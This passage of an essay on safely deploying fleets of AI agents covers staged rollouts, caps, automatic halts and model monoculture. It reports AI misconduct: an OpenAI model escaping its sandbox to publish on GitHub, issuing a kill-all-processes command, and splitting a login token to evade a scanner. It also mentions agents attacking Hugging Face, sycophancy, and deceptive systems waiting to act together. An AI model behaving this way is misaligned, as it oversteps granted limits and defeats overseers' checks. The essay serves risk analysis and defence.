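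For a fleet of a million instances with 1% in the trial, 24 hours amounts to 240,000 instance-hours:

| Failures per instance-hour | Chance of seeing one in 24 hours | Failures a day in the full fleet | Trial needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 2,400 | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 | 91% | 240 | 30 hours |
| One in a million | 21% | 24 | 12.5 days |
| One in ten million | 2.4% | 2.4 | 125 days |

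With the trial, the operator will probably find a flaw with a rate of one in 100,000 after two or three failures instead of 240. But the operator will almost certainly miss a flaw with a rate of one in ten million, which would then cause about 2.4 failures a day across the full fleet. *Canary Release*, a guide for programmers, recommends finishing such a rollout within minutes or hours, which is long enough to find common bugs but far too short to find rare destructive actions.

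Someone also has to recognise each failure. If people report only one in ten, the 91% in the table drops to 21%. If the old version already causes five failures in 240,000 instance-hours, an increase to about seven could easily be chance. Operators therefore often compare the trial group with a randomly chosen group running the old version.

The results of one stage can determine the size of the next. By the rule of three, a clean first day in this trial gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 240,000 instance-hours. At that rate, doubling the trial group would lead to about six failures the next day, and releasing the new version to everyone would lead to about 300. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal version for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Each expansion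 depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the cars will run without failure for a set period, based on their record so far.

### What a trial group misses

The formula assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate. If a flaw appears only during a rare event, the trial has to be running when the event happens, and the number of instances in it hardly matters. For an event that occurs once in 2,000 days on average, a one-day trial has a 0.05% chance of including it and a 30-day trial has a 1.5% chance. A trial would have to run for about 16 years to have a 95% chance. Flaws that make a whole fleet fail at once often appear only during rare events, so this limitation is serious.

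Google had such a failure in 2025. According to the company's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google added a feature to the system that checks customers' usage quotas on 29 May and released it region by region. No region had a problem, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June someone made such a change and left some fields blank by mistake. Unlike the code, the policy data went to every region within seconds, and it crashed the software in all of them. The same could happen to an operator of AI agents who tests a new model for weeks and then changes every agent's instructions at once.

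Besides simulating outages, operators can look for some dormant flaws by setting a test system's clock to a date such as the last day of the tax year.

A staged rollout can also fail to limit harm if people notice the harm late. Suppose the operator gives a new version to 1% of the fleet and doubles that share every day, so that the whole fleet has it on the eighth day. A flaw in the new version causes one failure per 100,000 instance-hours, and each failure takes ten days to discover. About 1,000 failures will have occurred by the time anyone learns of the first.

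Rolling back a model does not undo what its instances have already done. If a new version deletes files as soon as it starts, a trial group of 10,000 instances could delete 10,000 sets of files before anyone reacts. The first trial group should therefore be small enough that the operator can repair any damage it does. Ten instances would be enough to expose a flaw that common.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an irreversible action during a small trial. An internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contribution, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it. Nobody was hurt, but a leaked customer database would be just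 as hard to recall.

### How developers stage their releases

While testing this model in limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI found failures that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, changed the training, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access.

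This is a good example of a trial working as intended. But OpenAI judged every action that the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. Low severity may be a fair description of that outcome, but if a thousand copies issued the same command, it might not time out every time.

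A large test also needs staging if its agents can affect outside systems, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

Anthropic had more trouble finding faults in its programming agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the agent worse, although the weights stayed the same:

| Change | Time until Anthropic reversed or fixed it |
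|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 34 days |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 days |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 4 days |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it occurred only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

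The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Whenever staged rollouts overlap, users have many combinations of versions, and it takes longer to work out which change caused a problem. Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with soak periods in which the change runs for a while before it spreads further.

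A staged rollout also fails if nobody measures the behavior that goes wrong. For example, users in a small trial had liked OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Pinning a version and going back

Business customers who pin a model, meaning they choose a fixed version, can run their own staged rollout of a new version and go back if it causes trouble.

The major developers all offer fixed model versions in some form. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and configuration behind a model's identifier will never change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recommends named models for business use, while its "chat-latest" label moves regularly to the newest model in ChatGPT. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini models* distinguishes numbered stable models, which usually don't change, from names that point to the latest stable version. Google could replace its experimental models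 without notice.

Pinning a model keeps its weights the same, but Anthropic warns that it may still change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the way the system picks each word. In September 2026, three days after releasing two new models, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. The models kept their names, so their behaviour changed even for customers who had chosen a fixed name. This change was an improvement, but a harmful one could reach customers in the same way.

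Pins also expire. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, and it can move faster for safety reasons. On 14 January 2027 it will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. Customers who now use different models may therefore move to the same one at about the same time. A company can avoid the rush by moving a few agents early, but this takes staff time, and the company can't return to the old model after the deadline.

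### Staggered schedules and varied settings

Suppose 10,000 agents each query a database once a day, and the database is down for ten minutes a day at a random time. If all the agents run at midnight, the outage affects all 10,000 of them on about one day in 144. If they run at evenly spaced times, it affects about 70 every day. The average is the same, but 70 affected agents a day are much easier to deal with, and the operator discovers the problem on the first day.

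Staggering makes some results arrive almost a day later than they could, which may matter very little for work that isn't urgent. OpenAI charges 30% less for requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% less for up to eight. The customer doesn't choose the exact time, though, so these discounts could bunch requests together instead of spreading them out. Staggering also does nothing against a cause that lasts for days, such as a flawed update.

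Operators can also vary the agents' settings. If every agent must ask a human before deleting more than 100 records, a fault that makes each agent delete 99 triggers none of these checks. If the limits ranged from 20 to 200, some agents would stop and ask, which would warn the operator about the rest. Varied instructions might help in the same way, because the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model fails.

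However, each variant needs its own tests and may contain a new flaw. Some customers will also get limits that are stricter or looser than they need.

### Caps and automatic halts

A cap limits how many destructive actions agents can take in a given period. A cap on each agent does little against a common shock, so the fleet as a whole needs one too.

Choosing a cap is difficult because the fleet's workload varies. If the fleet needs 200 bulk deletions on a normal day and 600 at the end of the month, a daily cap of 600 never blocks ordinary work but allows 400 wrongful deletions on a normal day. A cap of 250 allows only 50, but it blocks more than half the deletions needed at the end of the month unless people approve the extra ones. Even the looser cap would help in a common shock that would otherwise cause 5,000 wrongful deletions.

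Since July 2026, OpenAI has let customers set a monthly spending limit. Once they reach it, their requests return an error. This protects against a large bill, but it is a poor way to limit damage, because an agent can delete a database for a few cents and a fleet can spend a month's budget in an hour.

An automatic halt stops the fleet when failures cluster. For a fleet with ten independent failures a day, a rule that stops every agent after six failures in one clock hour would produce a false alarm about once every 22 years. With a limit of five, it would do so about once every 18 months.

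Detection time matters more. If a shock causes 5,000 failures spread evenly over an hour, the sixth occurs after about four seconds. If each failure takes five minutes to show up in the log, about 420 agents have failed before the halt. If all 5,000 fail within the first minute, the halt prevents none of the failures.

OpenAI's monitoring for its GPT-6 Astra model can stop a conversation for review, but it runs while the agent works, so the agent could finish a quick deletion before the check is complete. The monitoring also acts on one conversation at a time. Halting the whole fleet would require counting alerts across all conversations.

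Halts interrupt useful work and can leave a job half done, with money withdrawn from one account but not yet paid into another. A faulty halt could also stop every agent for no reason. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

A halt that sends 10,000 agents the same error message puts them all in the same unusual situation, and some may try to get around the halt. The Replit agent responded to empty query results with destructive commands. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using a login token, the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled it later. It is safer to halt agents from outside, by stopping their processes and revoking their passwords.

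### A simulated wave of selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested several of these measures on simulated agents that manage people's investments. The agents traded 20 large American stocks, with price movements resampled from real returns between 1990 and 2022. In the main simulations, they managed 5% of the market. Each agent formed opinions about the stocks, partly shared with other agents on the same model, and checked its risk daily. Half the agents sold when their portfolios became too volatile, and 30% had a rule to halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

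These rules protect individual clients, but they can cause a wave of selling if many agents follow them at once. A fall in prices triggers some sales, which push prices down further and make them more volatile, triggering more sales.

Kohli measured tail liquidation, the five-day fall in the market caused by the agents alone that is exceeded only 1% of the time. Without any countermeasures it was roughly 1.4% to 2% of the market's value, depending on the set of simulations. The table shows how each measure changed it:

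| Measure | Change in tail liquidation | Days on which the limit restricted trading |
|---|---|---|
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% | – |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | – |
| Moderate limit on agents' share of trading | −35% | 15% |
| Tightest limit on agents' share of trading | −59% | 54% |
| Varied settings, spread trades and moderate limit | −63% | 0.7% |
| Ten equally popular model providers | +0.2% | – |
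| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% | – |

The combination cut tail liquidation by 63% (± 4 percentage points) at no measurable cost to clients. The moderate limit rarely took effect once the other two measures had spread out the selling. Adding noise to the agents' opinions made them trade far more and cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year.

Using more providers had no effect on tail liquidation because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. Similar opinions led to crowding in particular stocks, but only the risk rules made agents sell the whole market, and those rules were the same whichever model an agent used. Using more providers helped when a single provider made an error. False information given to a provider with 80% of the agents pushed the market down by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it went to one of ten equal providers.

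The best measure also depended on the agents' selling rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varied settings cut tail liquidation by 65% and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, varied settings made no clear difference, but spreading trades cut tail liquidation by 34%. Kohli's simplified mathematics had suggested the opposite pairing of measures and rules, which is a reason to simulate such measures before relying on them.

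Kohli acknowledges two limits of the simulation. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and it leaves out traders who might anticipate the selling and either absorb it or make it worse.

The results may also not apply to other kinds of harm. Selling a stock is normally harmless, and most of the damage comes from many agents selling at once. Spreading the sales over five days gives buyers time to absorb them. Deleting the wrong database does the same damage on any day, so spreading 5,000 deletions over five days helps only if someone notices the first ones and stops the rest, or if repair staff would otherwise be overwhelmed.

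Kohli's agents also sold because of numerical thresholds that someone had chosen and could easily vary. An agent that mistakes an outage for an empty database may have no such threshold to adjust. In that case the error comes from the model's own judgement, so the choice of provider could matter much more than it did in the simulation.

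## Is a uniform fleet easier or harder to make safe than a diverse one?

Caps and staggered schedules can help with any model, but an operator still has to choose between running one model and several. Researchers call reliance on a single model, or on very similar ones, a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where a single crop is easy to manage but one pest can eat all of it.

### Ten models, each with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw

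Suppose an operator can choose among ten equally good models. Each has a 1% chance of a severe hidden flaw that would make every agent running on it fail. If the whole fleet runs on one model, there is a 1% chance of losing all of it.

If the operator splits the fleet equally among the ten models and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The operator is then almost ten times as likely to have a loss, but the loss will usually be only a tenth of the fleet. The expected loss is 1% of the fleet either way.

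Different models do share some weaknesses. Suppose instead that half of each model's risk comes from a single flaw that all ten would have in common. The table shows the chance of losing at least a given share of the fleet:

| Share of the fleet lost | One model | Ten models, independent flaws | Ten models, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth or more | 1% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Two tenths or more | 1% | 0.43% | 0.61% |
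| Three tenths or more | 1% | 0.011% | 0.50% |
| Half or more | 1% | One in 41 million | 0.50% |

A fleet running one model is safer than a fleet running several only if the failure of a tenth of the agents would be a catastrophe. For example, if every agent has permission to delete a company's main database, the agents running a single flawed model are enough to destroy it, and adding models makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. The company can probably survive such a failure if the agents running each model can reach only a tenth of the data. An operator who wants to benefit from several models therefore has to separate their permissions too.

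If damage rises faster than the number of failures, ten models also cause less damage on average, even though the expected number of failures is the same. The table probably understates their advantage, because it counts two flawed models as a joint loss even if they fail months apart.

### What one model makes easier

A single model should be better tested than each of the ten, which the table doesn't account for. By the rule of three, three million tests without a failure put one model's failure rate below about one in a million. If the operator divides the same tests among ten models, the upper limit for each is ten times higher, about one in 100,000.

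Operators also learn more from each incident in a uniform fleet. Suppose each model has five flaws that people discover only when an agent fails. With one model, operators have to discover five flaws this way, and each fix protects every agent, while with ten models that have different flaws, they have to discover fifty. But the first failure from a flaw may involve the whole uniform fleet, and a bad patch can reach every agent as quickly as a good one.

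A uniform fleet can also leave out weak models. If nine of the ten models have a 0.5% chance of a severe flaw and the tenth has a 5.5% chance, the average is still 1%, but running everything on one of the better nine halves the expected loss. To do this, the operator must know which model is weak, and an operator who knew that could also drop it and keep the other nine.

The more weaknesses the available models have in common, the stronger the case for choosing one and testing it thoroughly. If the operator can survive anything short of losing half the fleet, and flaws are independent, testing would have to bring the single model's risk below one in 41 million to make a uniform fleet safer than a diverse one, which is hopeless. If half the risk is shared, testing only has to bring the single model's risk below 0.5%.

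### Replacing and checking a failing model

If one of ten models fails, the other nine can take over its work by each doing about 11% more. With only two models, the remaining one has to do twice as much. A uniform fleet has no other model to switch to, unless the operator keeps one in reserve.

Different models can also check each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models failing on the same inputs. In the report's hypothetical example, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud. They have different jobs but are all adapted from one model. Fraudsters find a pattern of language that the model misreads, and all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are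 legitimate. The fraud continues until human auditors notice it.

Someone who prefers uniformity could reply that once the auditors have found the pattern, a single fix to the underlying model repairs all five agents. The most important factor is therefore how much damage the agents do before anyone notices. Fraud might cause weeks of modest losses in that time, while agents that delete data could do all of their damage before the fix.

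Reid and colleagues acknowledge that agents normally share one model, because using different models takes more resources and makes the system less predictable and harder to maintain. They suggest giving all the agents the same unfamiliar cases and checking whether they miss the same ones. They also warn that comparing the wording of answers can overstate diversity, since two agents may express the same idea differently.

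Diversity can also make a fleet less attractive to attackers. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million to develop and lets an attacker steal $10 from every agent it works on. Against a million agents on one model, it brings in $10 million. If the agents are split evenly among ten models and the exploit works on only one, it brings in $1 million and isn't worth developing. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda by Anwar and others, cites several studies in which the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, worked on different models.

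### Are all AI systems likely to be equally safe?

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably all be about equally well aligned. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so he expected most organisations to license an existing one. The few that trained their own would copy a method that had already worked, to avoid paying for a failed attempt. Developers would also use the first systems to help build the next ones, so the later systems would inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the first.

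If he is right, nearly all the risk in the ten-model example is shared, and splitting the fleet does almost nothing to reduce it. Either all the systems are aligned to about the same degree or none are, so getting the first one right becomes critical. He also expected fewer warnings, because deceptive systems with similar goals could all wait for the best moment to act against people, and none would expose the others by acting early.

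One critic objected that systems can be alike in some ways and different in others, since developers may use the same algorithms but fine-tune (further train) their models on very different data for different jobs. The critic expected alignment to depend a good deal on that fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does and doesn't affect whether it is really trying to do what people want.

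The critic seems to have the stronger argument about recklessness. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggested that software and instructions alone can greatly change how recklessly a model behaves. Recklessness also varies in degree, and a reckless agent has no reason to hide it, so small failures should often come before large ones. But if most agents get similar instructions, or a flaw appears only in a rare situation, the whole fleet could still fail without much warning.

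*Foundational Challenges* calls shared components "a blessing and a curse". Similar agents may find it easier to cooperate, but they are also more likely to fail together. Easier cooperation is at best a mixed benefit for safety, since it also helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Foundational Challenges* leaves open whether giving agents different personalities, ethical principles or fine-tuning would make a fleet diverse enough.

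Some evidence on fine-tuning comes from older and much simpler systems. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers trained from scratch on these photographs failed on the same people more often than classifiers based on one large shared model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among the classifiers that used the shared model, fine-tuning all of it gave more varied failures than leaving it unchanged and training only a small final step.

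A shared model doesn't always produce the most similar failures, because similarity also depends on how developers adapt the model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

A direct test would be to adapt one model for ten jobs, put all ten versions in the same misleading situation, and count how many do something destructive. If nearly all do, or nearly none, Hubinger's view looks right for that kind of failure. If the versions split more evenly, an operator can get useful diversity without buying a second model.

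### Can a better shared model make decisions worse?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture doesn't always perform better than a diverse set of systems in the absence of shocks, even if the shared system is more accurate than the alternatives. People who argue for a monoculture usually accept that it is vulnerable to shocks but assume that it performs better the rest of the time.

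In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

The advantage of separate evaluators is that they make different mistakes. If a shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm has an independent chance to correct the error. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the problem can arise under two conditions:

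1. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is still better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking.
2. The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

A small invented example meets these conditions. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Every pair in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for a human and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires:

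| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own evaluators. Together they miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time instead of 11.6%.

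That loss is tiny, and such losses have a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one that self-interested firms settle on. A factor of two would still be a serious loss.

The proof assumes that advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a source is systematically wrong, the loss can be unlimited, although a weaker limit applies if the source is only somewhat biased. A severe hidden flaw may well make a model systematically wrong in the situation that triggers it, so this result gives little reassurance about mass failures.

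The results in both papers also depend on the firms competing for the same candidates. Two agents that tidy separate databases don't compete, so sharing an accurate model doesn't harm them in this way. The argument is more relevant to agents that buy, trade or recruit.

### People whom every system fails

Failures can also affect the same people repeatedly. When one bank's software wrongly rejects someone, that person can apply to another bank, but this doesn't help if every bank's software makes the same mistake.

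Bommasani and colleagues measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same comparison for commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In one test of recognising spoken digits, three systems failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many.

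Improving individual systems did little for the people whom every system had failed. When one system improved, cases that all its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on, but only about 10% of its actual improvements. One Amazon system corrected 78 such cases in a year and failed on 78 new ones.

This doesn't show that shared components caused the joint failures. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups said the researchers knew nothing about the models or training data behind these products. Some cases may also be hard for everybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one defines independence and which models and questions one includes.

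Replacing AI with people doesn't guarantee diversity either. In a comparison on images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were right or wrong together more often, relative to chance, than two AI models were.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million real job applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics, whose models recommended or rejected applicants based on how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

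Shared models explain part of this, since 42 of them screened applicants for more than one company. But different models also used some of the same data about each applicant. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against someone in many applications even if every employer had a different model.

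Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A shared algorithm only changes which ten. It may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking.

This reply is a good one when a fixed number of things are being handed out, but the number of databases that agents can destroy isn't fixed. A fleet running on one model can destroy all of them or none. The reply is also weaker for medical diagnosis or speech recognition, where helping one person doesn't mean turning away another. Applying the argument to a new case requires knowing whether the total harm is fixed and whether a second system would work for the people the first one fails.

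Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together have more information than one of the same quality. They argue that a single system could combine all the algorithms and do at least as well, though they doubt this is practical. An AI fleet could do something similar by requiring two models to approve every destructive action. If each model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that makes it approve the wrong actions, the chance that the whole fleet is exposed is 0.01%. If the models share half of that risk, the chance rises to about 0.5%. The second check costs money and sometimes blocks an action the user wanted.

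### Limiting dependence in advance

Nagaraj and Lee argue that society should limit its dependence on any one underlying model before something goes wrong, because some harm can't be reversed. Monitoring can limit a failure that takes hours to develop, but it can't undo a payment that has already left the country. They also expect companies to do too little by themselves, because a company that adds to a shared risk bears only part of the resulting harm.

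Their proof that nothing can substitute for prevention rests partly on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. In practice, an operator can sometimes make such an action reversible. For example, if a storage system keeps every deleted file for thirty days, and agents have no permission to shorten that period, a mistaken deletion can be undone within that time.

Their own framework also includes another form of prevention, removing a dangerous ability altogether. A fleet running one model that cannot access its backups is safer from losing them than a fleet running ten models that can, and it may be much cheaper. But some dangerous abilities are essential to the agent's job. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to be able to send money.

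A limit on each model's share of the market would therefore be most useful where the harm is irreversible and the agents need the ability that causes it. Even there, it protects only against flaws that the models don't share. In the example where half the risk is shared, no limit could bring the chance of losing everything below 0.5%. Customers forced to use a worse model might also have more failures on ordinary days.

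Before setting a limit, a regulator could check repair records to see how much of the damage from past failures was permanent, and run several models through the same simulated outage to see how many fail.
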